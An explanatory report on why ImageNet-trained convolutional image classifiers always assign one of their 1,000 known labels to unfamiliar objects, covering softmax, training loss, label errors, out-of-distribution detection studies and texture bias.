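# Why convolutional image classifiers give unfamiliar images the labels of familiar classes, and how far their labels can be trusted

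## Why can an image classifier not answer "none of these"?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category. Many of the best-known ones since 2012 have been convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on labelled photographs. These photographs usually come from ImageNet-1K, a 2012 dataset with about 1.28 million training photographs under 1,000 labels. Researchers still rely on it, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call accuracy on ImageNet-1K the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

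The 1,000 labels are the classifier's known classes. It returns one of them for any picture, whether the picture shows a beagle, a human face, a newly invented symbol or television static. Some label always scores highest, and the answer shows only which one did, though people tend to read it as a finding about the picture. This limit comes partly from the arithmetic of the last step and partly from the training, so a more accurate network of the same design has it too.

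### A list with no general terms

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they chose the 1,000 classes for a yearly competition. They drew on WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts ("synsets") and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with beagle under dog and dog under animal. They allowed no class to be an ancestor of another, which in principle keeps the labels from overlapping. This rule also excludes the general labels a classifier could use when it can't identify something specific. Because the list includes "beagle", it can't include "dog" or "animal", so the classifier can't answer "some kind of dog" as a person unsure of the breed might.

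The classes were chosen largely by chance and to suit the contest. In 2010 the organisers picked synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. For 2011 they changed 321 of them, dropping classes such as "New Zealand beach" because there is no sensible way to draw a box around a beach. For 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has not changed since. They count 120 breeds in it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, put dogs at more than a tenth of the dataset and ask whether that reflects human experience or just the perspective of dog owners.

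Far fewer of the classes cover people. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* counts 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet collection, but only three among the 1,000 classes the organisers took from it: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Since all three descend from "person" in WordNet, the rule that no class may be an ancestor of another excludes a general class for people.

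The same page lists every label, numbered from 0 to 999. For things that hang from the neck, it has three ties (bolo tie at 451, bow tie at 457 and Windsor tie at 906), a necklace at 679 and a chain at 488, but no pendant, locket, medallion or amulet. The organisers' own list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, gives the same result. A bolo tie is a cord worn around the neck with an ornamental clasp at the front, so it can look like a pendant.

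### From pixels to scores

A photograph might show a newly invented symbol, worn as a metal pendant on a cord, that appears in none of the classifier's training photographs. Software scales and crops the picture, typically to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's entire input is 150,528 numbers.

The early layers apply filters, which are small grids of weights, say three pixels by three. The program places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight covering it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole picture. This operation is called convolution, which gives the network its name. For a single colour, the three columns of a filter might hold −1, 0 and 1. On a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch where each of the three rows goes from dark to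 bright with values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. This filter therefore gives high values at vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

Training sets the filters of a CNN. Later layers apply their filters to the maps of values that earlier layers produce, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns, perhaps a curve, a glint on metal, or a cord against cloth. *Losses, Back-Propagation, and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tomasi, 2022) describes the CNN as a restricted deep network with vastly fewer parameters. Much of this reduction comes from using the same filter at every position in the picture. A three-by-three colour filter has 27 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel would need 150,528.

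The network performs these same steps whether or not the object is familiar, so its filters multiply and add for the pendant just as they do for a beagle.

By the end of this process the network has condensed the picture into a feature vector, f, which is the list of numbers just before the last layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN from 2015, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer turns them into one raw score for each class, the logit. The rule, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* sets out in textbook form, is

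z = Wf + b

Here W holds one row of weights for each class, b holds one constant for each class, and z is the list of 1,000 logits. To get the logit for "bolo tie", the program multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, adds up the 2,048 products and adds the class's constant. The pendant has a cord and is small and shiny. If certain features went with cords and small shiny objects in the training photographs, those features probably have positive weights for both "bolo tie" and "necklace".

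The classifier's label is the class with the highest logit, and one of the 1,000 logits is always the highest. Nguyen's *Softmax Regression* describes the boundary between any two classes as a flat surface in the space of feature vectors. The classes divide the whole space into regions, with no gaps or outer limit, so even a very unusual feature vector falls in the region of some class.

### What softmax keeps and what it discards

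Users seldom see logits. They see percentages, which come from a formula called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

The largest of the 1,000 results is the classifier's confidence, which the papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In an invented example, the pendant gets a logit of 9 for bolo tie, 7 for necklace, 6 for chain, and 0 for each of the other 997 classes. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives the same confidence, because confidence depends only on the differences between logits.

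| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit minus 5 | exp(logit minus 5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolo tie | 9 | 8,103.1 | 76.4% | 4 | 54.60 | 76.4% |
| Necklace | 7 | 1,096.6 | 10.3% | 2 | 7.39 | 10.3% |
| Chain | 6 | 403.4 | 3.8% | 1 | 2.72 | 3.8% |
| 997 others together | 0 each | 997.0 | 9.4% | −5 each | 6.72 | 9.4% |
| Total | | 10,600.1 | | | 71.42 | |

The classifier reports "bolo tie, 76%" both times. Subtracting 5 from a logit divides its exponential by about 148, and because this happens to every term above and below the line, the factor cancels. Only the gaps between logits survive. If every class scores badly and bolo tie scores slightly less badly than the rest, softmax reports the same thing as it would for a picture on which bolo tie scores well and the rest do not. (Stretching the gaps does matter: with all the logits doubled, the 76% becomes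 98%.)

A logit also means nothing by itself. Nguyen points out that adding the same set of weights to every row of W, and the same amount to every constant in b, can change all the logits without changing any prediction. Within one trained network, the general level of the logits may still differ between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but converting the logits to percentages removes any such difference.

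The percentage can also rise without any new evidence for the winning class. If the score for bolo tie stays at 9 while the scores for necklace and chain drop to 0, bolo tie's share rises from 76% to 89%. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suspected this effect in "fooling" images, which are built to get a high score for a class they look nothing like. In many of them, the other classes had unusually low scores, which reduce the total that softmax divides by.

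Softmax divides 100% among the classes, so with 1,000 classes the top share can never fall below 0.1%, and even then the classifier returns that class's label. *Radial Prediction Layers* (Herta and Voigt, 2019) traces this to a "closed world assumption" that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. The assumption is a design choice, and the paper proposes a replacement for softmax whose probabilities can sum to less than one, so all of them can be small at once.

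An image classifier that uses softmax cannot answer "none of these" because its scores for the classes it knows must add up to 100%. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, imagine a model whose only classes are cat and dog. In their made-up example, the model returns 15% and 85% for a picture of a cactus. For a photograph of a cat and a dog together, it returns 50% and 50%. A user might take the even split for doubt, when the model may have picked up the features of both animals. A low top score can therefore mean that two labels are right or that none is. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in a third of the ImageNet-1K validation images, the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to measure accuracy.

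### What training rewards

Training cannot teach the network to give every class a low score when none fits. This is because of the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

Tomasi notes that a count of right and wrong answers cannot be used for training. A tiny change in one weight almost never flips an answer, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Classifiers instead use a smoother measure, cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the photograph with the logits above were a training example labelled "bolo tie", its loss would be −ln 0.764, or 0.27. With the label "necklace", it would be −ln 0.103, or 2.27. Training computes how each weight affects the loss and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, over millions of examples.

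The nudge to the correct class's logit is 1 minus that class's probability, and the nudge to every other logit is minus that class's probability. In the "bolo tie" case that means +0.236 for bolo tie, −0.103 for necklace, −0.038 for chain, and −0.094 spread over the remaining 997. Apart from rounding, these add up to zero, as they always do for softmax with cross-entropy. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the percentages nor the loss, so nothing in the loss favours low scores for all 1,000 classes at once. Learning a feature that separates a bolo tie from a Windsor tie lowers the loss, but learning one that separates a bolo tie from a pendant, which is not a listed class, does so only if the feature also helps to tell the listed classes apart.

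The training photographs cannot supply what the loss lacks, because each has one label and that label is never "none". Russakovsky and colleagues collected the photographs by searching for the names of each class on several image search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then gave paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a definition of the class and asked whether each picture contained the object. They kept a picture only if a convincing majority of the workers' votes said it did.

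The organisers kept some of the pictures that the workers had voted down for a separate contest in object detection, where a program must find and box every instance of 200 kinds of object. These pictures made up 24% of the training set, because detection programs need to learn where not to draw a box. Nobody saw a need for them in classification, where the task was to name what was there. As the sample on Hugging Face's page shows, contestants submitted five class numbers per test image, each pointing to a line in the list of labels. The format had no number for "I don't know". A developer can add a 1,001st class for everything else, but must then find photographs to represent it.

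ImageNet-1K contains images that show none of its 1,000 classes but are labeled with one anyway. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues had the full validation set rechecked by trained annotators and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. On 1,886 of the 50,000 images, or 3.8%, they found no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Earlier efforts had found similar proportions of such images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5% for the 625 classes it covered. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that in an older check called ReaL, raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the validation images, though some of those images may show a class that nobody had proposed.

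The method of collection probably explains much of the gap between five errors in 1,500 and one label in eight. Kisel and colleagues stress that the workers saw only one suggested label, which they confirmed or rejected. Many evidently accepted tigers as "tiger cats", which WordNet defines as cats with striped coats, since OpenCLIP, a newer model that matches pictures to text, labels nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" training photographs as tigers. Someone who checks the labels by asking the same lenient question will tend to agree with the workers.

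Under the usual accuracy score, a network earns a point on the 1,886 pictures only if it repeats the wrong label. Volkov and colleagues leave these images out of their scoring, which is fair to the networks but means that no answer to them affects the score. Their work covers only the validation set, and they make no claim about the training photographs. If the share there were the same, the network would be trained to give a class name to some 48,000 pictures that show none of the classes.

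### Faces, plates and keyboards

In the early 2010s, the engineer Pete Warden worked at Jetpac, a start-up whose demonstration phones ran AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* (2018), he recalls that when visitors pointed the phones at their own faces, the phones displayed something like "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". Warden's explanation is that AlexNet had no labels for people, while most of the training photographs of oxygen masks and seat belts had a face in them.

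ImageNet-1K has few classes for people, such as bridegroom and scuba diver, but many of its other classes contain pictures of faces. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked every face in the 1.43 million ImageNet-1K images they examined. They found at least one face in 17% of the images, and in more than half the images of 106 classes. Faces appeared in 59% of clothing images and 48% of musical instrument images, but in under 2% of bird images. A network that must give a face one of the ImageNet-1K labels therefore has many classes available whose images often include faces.

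However, a count of faces cannot show that the network uses them. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested 15 networks on copies of the images with every face blurred, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, so networks can evidently recognize the known classes mostly without faces. But unlike AlexNet, these networks never saw a clear face in training, and the experiment did not test pictures that show little besides a face. Warden's account remains the likely one, though it is a recollection and includes no tally of how often each label came up.

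He also describes a plate that the phone labelled "toilet seat". He writes that the original categories included no plates, and that the closest white circular object was a toilet. The class list does include "plate", as number 923, but it is listed between "menu" and "guacamole" and its WordNet number puts it with the foods, so it seems to mean a plateful of food rather than the crockery. An empty white plate could well have had no class of its own.

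A newer case prompted Warden to write. Plant Village, a team he worked with, had a phone app that recognised crop diseases well when users pointed it at leaves, but it also labelled a computer keyboard as a damaged crop.

All these are out-of-set images, which means that they show none of the known classes. Whether an image is out-of-set depends on the classifier's list of classes. The keyboard photograph is out-of-set for the crop app but is an ordinary test image for AlexNet, because ImageNet-1K has a class for computer keyboards (number 508). Most papers say "out-of-distribution", or OOD, which is a looser term. Herta and Voigt, for instance, call an input novel if the chance of drawing it as a training example is about zero. By that definition, a drawing of a beagle could count as novel if no training image has the same style, although "beagle" would be the correct answer.

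An out-of-set image is near if it closely resembles a known class and far if it does not. Warden's example of a near image is a dog breed that is missing from the 1,000 classes but looks almost identical to a listed breed. Bendale and Boult give a near example, a fish from outside the list that their network labelled a hammerhead shark, and a far one, a picture of rocks that it labelled a baseball. There is no agreed line between near and far, and it can be unclear whether an image is outside the set at all. The pendant is a near case, and if enough of the cord is in view, a generous annotator might accept "necklace" for it. If the photograph is cropped to the metal symbol alone, it shows nothing on the list, but the network still produces its 1,000 scores.

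## Does an unknown object get the label of the nearest class?

Warden said the plate was labelled "toilet seat" because a toilet was the closest white circular object on the list. The broader rule that an unknown object gets the label of the known class it resembles most works for some close lookalikes, but it often fails in experiments that test it on whole classes of objects. How badly it fails depends on what "nearest" means.

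"Nearest" can mean nearest in pixel values. To measure this distance between two photographs, a program subtracts each pixel value in one from the value at the same position in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. By this measure, a silver pendant on black velvet may well be closer to a street lamp at night than to the same pendant on a white tablecloth.

The same formula, applied to feature vectors, gives the distance between two pictures in a network's feature space. Training shapes the features to separate the known classes, so the colour of the tablecloth should affect this distance less. But each network has its own feature space, so the class closest to a picture can differ from one network to another.

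People usually mean something else by "nearest", either that two things look alike or that they are related as concepts. These two senses can also pick different classes. For example, an empty plate looks rather like a toilet seat, but a hierarchy of concepts would put it closer to a soup bowl.

### A distance with a head start

The classifier itself does not look for the nearest anything. It returns the class with the highest logit. A little algebra shows how this relates to distance. If wₖ is the row of weights for class k and bₖ is its constant, the class with the highest logit is also the class with the smallest value of

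‖f − wₖ‖² − ‖wₖ‖² − 2bₖ

The first term is the squared distance between the picture's feature vector and the class's row of weights. The other two terms do not depend on the picture. They add a fixed amount to each class's score, and this amount is larger for some classes than for others.

The label a network gives need not be the nearest class, even in the network's own feature space. Suppose a network had only two features, and the pendant's feature vector was (3, 2). Let the weights be (2, 2) for "bolo tie" and (6, 1) for "necklace", with both constants at zero. The squared distance from the pendant to the weights is 1 for bolo tie and 10 for necklace, so bolo tie is closer. But the logits are 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 for bolo tie and 3 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 20 for necklace, so the network labels the pendant "necklace".

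### Agreement with the nearest training photograph

The most direct test of the rule is in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020), by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues. They removed one class from a set of training images, trained a network on the rest and then gave it pictures of the missing class. For each picture, they checked whether the network gave it the label of the closest training image. For example, if the 9s are removed from a set of handwritten digits and the closest training image to one of those 9s is a 4, the result fits the rule if the network labels that 9 as a 4.

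They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, here grouped under 20 broad labels) and 100 classes of ImageNet. They left out one class at a time, covering all ten digits and three classes from each of the other collections.

They also compared ordinary training with robust training, which aims to make a network resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture. One of their two methods, TRADES, adds a term to the cross-entropy loss that grows if changing a training image in any way, up to a set distance, changes the network's probabilities. The table gives the average agreement, with a range for robust training because they tried four versions of it. The row for chance shows the agreement expected from guessing evenly among the remaining classes.

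| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 11% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Nearest in pixels, ordinary training | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Nearest in pixels, robust training | 52–60% | 34–37% | 26–29% | 4–6% |
| Nearest in features, ordinary training | 50% | 82% | 66% | 12% |
| Nearest in features, robust training | 54–67% | 82–85% | 71–73% | 13–16% |

In all 80 models that Yang and colleagues report testing, the labels given to unknown objects matched those of the nearest photographs more often than chance, so they are not random. But networks with ordinary training on ImageNet classes, the collection closest to the classifiers in this report, usually did not assign the nearest label. They gave a picture of the missing class its nearest photograph's label only about 4% of the time in pixel space and 12% in feature space.

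The comparison with chance makes the agreement look slightly more meaningful than it is, because it assumes that every label is equally likely, which is seldom true. If a network and a nearest-photograph rule each gave half of all pictures to the same class, they would agree on at least a quarter of the pictures even if their answers on individual pictures were unrelated.

Agreement also varied widely depending on which class was missing from training. With ordinary training and distances measured in pixels, it was 76% when the 4s were missing from MNIST and 27% when the 1s were. In CIFAR-10 it was 36% for airplanes, 22% for deer and 15% for trucks, the last barely above chance. Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation for these differences, but they note that 4s and 9s look alike. They also found that colour images closer to the training images in pixel space were more likely to get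 the nearest image's label. This trend was weaker in feature space, and there was no clear trend for the digits.

Robust training raised agreement in nearly every comparison. This training holds the label steady within a small zone around each training image, but in 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unknown pictures fell inside that zone. Robust training therefore also changed the labels of pictures much further away, and the paper leaves open why.

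As agreement rose, accuracy on the known classes fell. For one of the missing ImageNet classes, the strongest setting raised agreement in pixel space from 4.7% to 7.2% but lowered accuracy on the known classes from 53% to 32%. Yang and colleagues also tried to train networks to follow the rule directly, by penalising any change of label within a ball around each training image, with a radius of up to half the distance to the closest image of another class. With airplanes missing from CIFAR-10, agreement reached 53%, but accuracy on the known classes fell from 90% to 62%.

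### What the 82% and the 12% measure

To get the feature-space figures, Yang and colleagues used a separately trained network to turn every picture into a vector. They treated these vectors as a new version of the dataset, with its own classifier and distances, so the figures don't describe the feature space of the networks in the pixel rows. Yang and colleagues say that the vectors may not capture similarity as people see it.

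On CIFAR-10, giving each test picture of a known class the label of its nearest training vector was right 88% or 89% of the time, and the trained classifier did equally well. Two methods this accurate must agree on at least three quarters of those pictures. They also agreed on 82% of pictures from the missing class, so their agreement extended to unfamiliar pictures in a space where the known classes already formed tidy groups. This doesn't show that a person would have chosen the same labels.

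The ImageNet vectors were poor. The nearest vector had the right label for only 14% of the known test pictures, and the classifier trained on the vectors was right for about 22%, compared with 53% for the ResNet-50 that worked from pixels. The 12% agreement on the missing class is therefore about as good as the nearest-vector rule gets on ImageNet, even for known classes. It is little evidence of how often a well-trained ResNet-50 chooses the nearest class in its own features, which might be much more often.

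The MNIST results suggest that good vectors are not enough either. The nearest vector gave the right digit 99% of the time for known classes, but agreement on a missing digit averaged only 50%.

The ResNet-50 in the pixel rows was also not a particularly strong example of its kind. It classified about half of its test pictures correctly among 100 classes, while a ResNet-50 tested three years later in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) classified 80% correctly among 1,000. The 4% result still justifies caution about pixel distance, because there is no obvious reason why better networks would follow it more closely.

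### Bagels, burritos and sea lions

How similar two classes look to people is harder to put into a formula, but the wrong labels give some idea of it. Bitterwolf and colleagues collected NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and checked each photograph by hand to make sure it showed none of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Some of the hardest NINCO classes clearly resemble an ImageNet-1K class, and networks often labeled donuts as bagels and quesadillas as burritos.

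The percentages for these pairs come from a detector, which rejects out-of-set images by comparing a score with a threshold. Here the threshold accepts 95% of the images of known classes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of out-of-set images that it also accepts. This detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the average vector of the closest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

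Bitterwolf and colleagues applied it to two networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B. ViT-B cuts the picture into patches and compares them with one another instead of relying on convolution. Both networks were trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with 21,843 classes, and then on the usual 1,000 classes.

| Out-of-set object | Label it often got | False acceptance, ViT-B | False acceptance, ConvNeXt-B |
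|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% | 87% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% | 75% |

The 84% for donuts is the share of donut pictures whose feature vectors were close enough to the average of some known class to pass as familiar, not the share that the transformer called bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues report which class was most often confused with each object, but not how often this happened. The 84% is still better evidence about feature-space nearness on ImageNet than the 12% above, because the distances come from the classifier's own features and the classifier is a good one.

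These are also some of the worst cases in the collection. Across all 64 classes, the average false acceptance rate with this detector was 27.5% for the transformer and 49.6% for ConvNeXt-B. An unknown class that closely resembles a known one is the kind that a distance-based detector will accept, so picking out the hardest classes tends to turn up such pairs. We can't tell from these pairs what label a network gives to an object that doesn't closely resemble any known class.

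In at least one of the pairs, fur seals and sea lions, the network could tell the two animals apart when it had a label for each, though most people find this hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the fur seal images to a transformer that still had the full ImageNet-21k list, which includes "fur seal". It labelled 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. The larger list also has a class for doughnuts, so both networks in the table had presumably been trained on labelled images of doughnuts before they were given the shorter list, which lacks that class.

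Newer work suggests that such near cases remain the hard ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images of 522 kinds of object outside the known classes, taken from the mislabelled part of ImageNet's validation set. Each image had been labelled as a known class, so many probably resemble that class. Experts compared each image with every known class it resembled to confirm that it belonged to none of them. Every combination of classifier and detector tested had a false acceptance rate of at least 51%. For the best methods trained on labelled images, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

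### Labels from the neighbours

An unknown object can also get the label of something beside it. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) collected 111 indoor and outdoor scenes containing objects outside a list of 150 known classes. They examined the labels that two segmentation models, SETR and Mask2Former, gave to those objects. Segmentation models label every pixel instead of the picture as a whole.

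The two models gave some unknown objects the label of a class that looked similar, such as tent for a parachute and minibike for Segways. But several times they gave the object the label of a common class next to it in the picture, such as wall, person or building, although the object looked nothing like it. In other cases the label fitted the setting, as when they labelled an object in a restroom a towel. The models often chose the same neighbouring classes, but their lookalike labels tended to differ.

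Galesso and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common each kind of error was. Their result may also apply only partly to classifiers that give one label per picture. A segmentation model has to label every patch, and in most training pictures a patch surrounded by wall is also wall.

A classifier may also label a familiar object in the background of a picture instead of the unfamiliar one. Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that is not on the ImageNet-1K list, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently labelled the picture as oranges, while a ResNet-50 labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. Since oranges are on the list, the picture is not out-of-set, and the transformer's label is correct for the background. But the label does not identify the animal, and a user might think it refers to the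 bat.

### Classes that collect strangers

Classifiers seem prone to giving unknown objects certain labels, whether or not the objects resemble those classes. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, reports that when a classifier of surgical instruments gave the label "Grasper", its average confidence was 79% for pictures from its usual source and 94% for out-of-set pictures from another collection, EndoSeg18.

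The feature vectors of the EndoSeg18 pictures mostly lay near those of the Grasper class. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests that the classifier leans towards this label for any instrument that does not clearly belong to another class. So these pictures mostly did get the label of the nearest class in feature space, but being nearest to Grasper may have meant little more than being unlike the other classes. The head start in the formula above could make a class dominate like this, though *OpenMIBOOD* did not test that explanation.

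An unfamiliar image can also get a label that means an object is absent. The same classifier had a "No-Instrument" class, and it gave that label higher scores on images from a third collection, Kvasir-SEG, than on its usual images. Kvasir-SEG consists of images of polyps in the bowel, so the label may often have been true, but it didn't help detect that the images came from a different part of medicine.

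Both cases come from one specialised classifier with few classes. They show that a class can attract unfamiliar objects, but not how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes do.

### Objects between the classes

A single label leaves out most of the information in the softmax scores. If a picture gets 60% for "lion" and 40% for "tiger", the object may be something between the two, and a program can use both scores to guess what it is. *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method based on this idea, called ConSE, which needs no further training of the classifier.

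ConSE relies on word vectors. These are lists of numbers, 500 per word in this case, that a separate program learns from text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Norouzi and colleagues trained theirs on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. ConSE takes the classifier's top T labels for a picture and averages their word vectors, weighting each by its probability:

f(x) = (1/Z) × [p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_T s_T]

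Here f(x) is the picture's position among the word vectors (not its feature vector), p₁ is the highest softmax probability, s₁ is the word vector of the label with that probability, and Z is the sum of the T probabilities. ConSE then picks the new word whose vector is closest in direction to f(x). In the paper's example, 0.6 × lion + 0.4 × tiger lies between the vectors for the two animals, probably close to the vector for "liger", a cross between them.

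For the invented pendant scores used earlier (76.4% bolo tie, 10.3% necklace, 3.8% chain), the weights would be 84%, 11% and 4%. The result would lie close to "bolo tie", shifted slightly towards jewellery. Whether "pendant" was the closest new word would depend on how people write about pendants and bolo ties, since the word vectors contain nothing about how either looks.

Norouzi and colleagues tested ConSE with an AlexNet-type CNN trained on the 1,000 classes, using pictures from 1,589 other classes that lie within two steps of a known class in the ImageNet hierarchy. The first guess was right for 9.4% of the pictures, compared with about 0.06% for random guessing, and the right answer was among the first five guesses for 24.7%. So the scores for the known classes contain information about unknown objects, even in a network from 2012. They contain less information about more distant objects,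 since the results got worse when Norouzi and colleagues extended the test to 7,860 and then to 20,900 classes.

The test was easier because ConSE chose only among the new classes, so it never had to detect that an object was new. Averaging also limits the method. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the result always lies somewhere among the word vectors of the known classes. This works for a liger, which belongs between a lion and a tiger, but the imaginary cat-and-dog classifier would place a cactus between cat and dog, even though the word vector for "cactus" lies elsewhere.

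## Which parts of a picture decide the label?

When an unknown object gets the label of something it resembles, the resemblance may lie in only part of the picture, and that part may not belong to the object. A pendant could get the label "bolo tie" because of its shape, the cord it hangs from or the shirt behind it. The arithmetic of the last layers allows any of these to contribute to the label, and experiments on other objects give some idea of how much each matters.

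### Evidence added up over the picture

ResNet-50 and many other CNNs get their feature vector by averaging. After its last convolution, ResNet-50 has a grid of seven by seven positions, each with its own list of 2,048 features. The network averages the 49 lists, a step called average pooling:

f = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₉) / 49

The logit for class k is the weighted sum wₖ · f plus the constant bₖ. Putting the average into this formula gives

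zₖ = [(wₖ · f₁ + bₖ) + (wₖ · f₂ + bₖ) + … + (wₖ · f₄₉ + bₖ)] / 49

Each term in round brackets is the score the class would get if every position had the features of that one. The logit is the mean of these 49 local scores. In the invented example from earlier, the pendant's logit of 9 for bolo tie might come about like this:

| Part of the picture | Positions | Local score for bolo tie | Contribution to the logit |
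|---|---|---|---|
| Cord | 10 | 24 each | 4.9 |
| Metal symbol | 6 | 17 each | 2.1 |
| Clothing | 33 | 3 each | 2.0 |
| Whole picture | 49 | 9 on average | 9.0 |

The mean of the 49 lists doesn't depend on their order, so it doesn't measure whether the parts form a bolo tie. High scores in a few places also make up for low scores elsewhere. Fragments that often occur in photographs of a class can therefore produce its label even when the object is absent.

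The formula is exact, but the score at each position does not depend only on that part of the picture. ResNet-50 has so many layers of filters that the whole picture can affect the features at each position, so the features at a point on the cord may depend on what hangs from it.

### Wheels without a bicycle

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets to test how well images can be classified from local evidence alone. They replaced most of the three-by-three filters in a ResNet-50 with one-by-one filters, so that each output position depends on only a small patch of the picture. A BagNet scores every patch for every class, then averages each class's scores across the patches, ignoring where the patches were.

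A BagNet that used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area, had the right label among its top five for 87.6% of test images. One that used patches of 17 by 17 pixels did so for 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a network, a picture of five unconnected wheels holds more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet's evidence comes from separate patches, so it is easy to see which ones count most. The strongest patches for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. Patches from typewriter keys often counted towards "handheld computer". The strongest patches for "groom" showed the place where a suit meets the neck, which also appears in many other classes. A BagNet and VGG-16, an ordinary CNN from 2014, both labelled one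 photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith". The BagNet's strongest patches were the edges of cucumber slices, which look like pieces of green apple.

BagNets do well on ImageNet using only small fragments of each picture, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks rely on such fragments. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge covered several separate patches of a picture, one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the changes in the logit from covering each patch should sum to the change from covering them all. This nearly held for VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

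They also covered the 100 small squares that most influenced a BagNet's decision, about 13% of the picture. The average probability of the class that had been leading fell to 15% in VGG-16, 26% in ResNet-50 and 37% in the deeper ResNet-152. VGG-16 behaved most like a BagNet even though it has no averaging step over the whole grid, so the formula alone doesn't determine how a trained network behaves.

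### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that fragments matter mainly for their surface texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known shows a cat with an elephant's skin, which a ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

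Ten people and four CNNs sorted these images into 16 broad categories such as cat, bottle and truck. To keep the test fair, Geirhos and colleagues used only shapes and textures that all four networks recognised when shown separately. When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

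The preference for texture came from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. This network classified by shape 81% of the time. Small fragments also became much less useful. A BagNet with patches of nine by nine pixels ranked the right label in its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones, even after training on the repainted pictures.

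Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in these images included colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. A network that averages over positions would therefore receive more evidence for the texture class, regardless of any bias towards shape or texture. The human participants answered by clicking on a silhouette icon for each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

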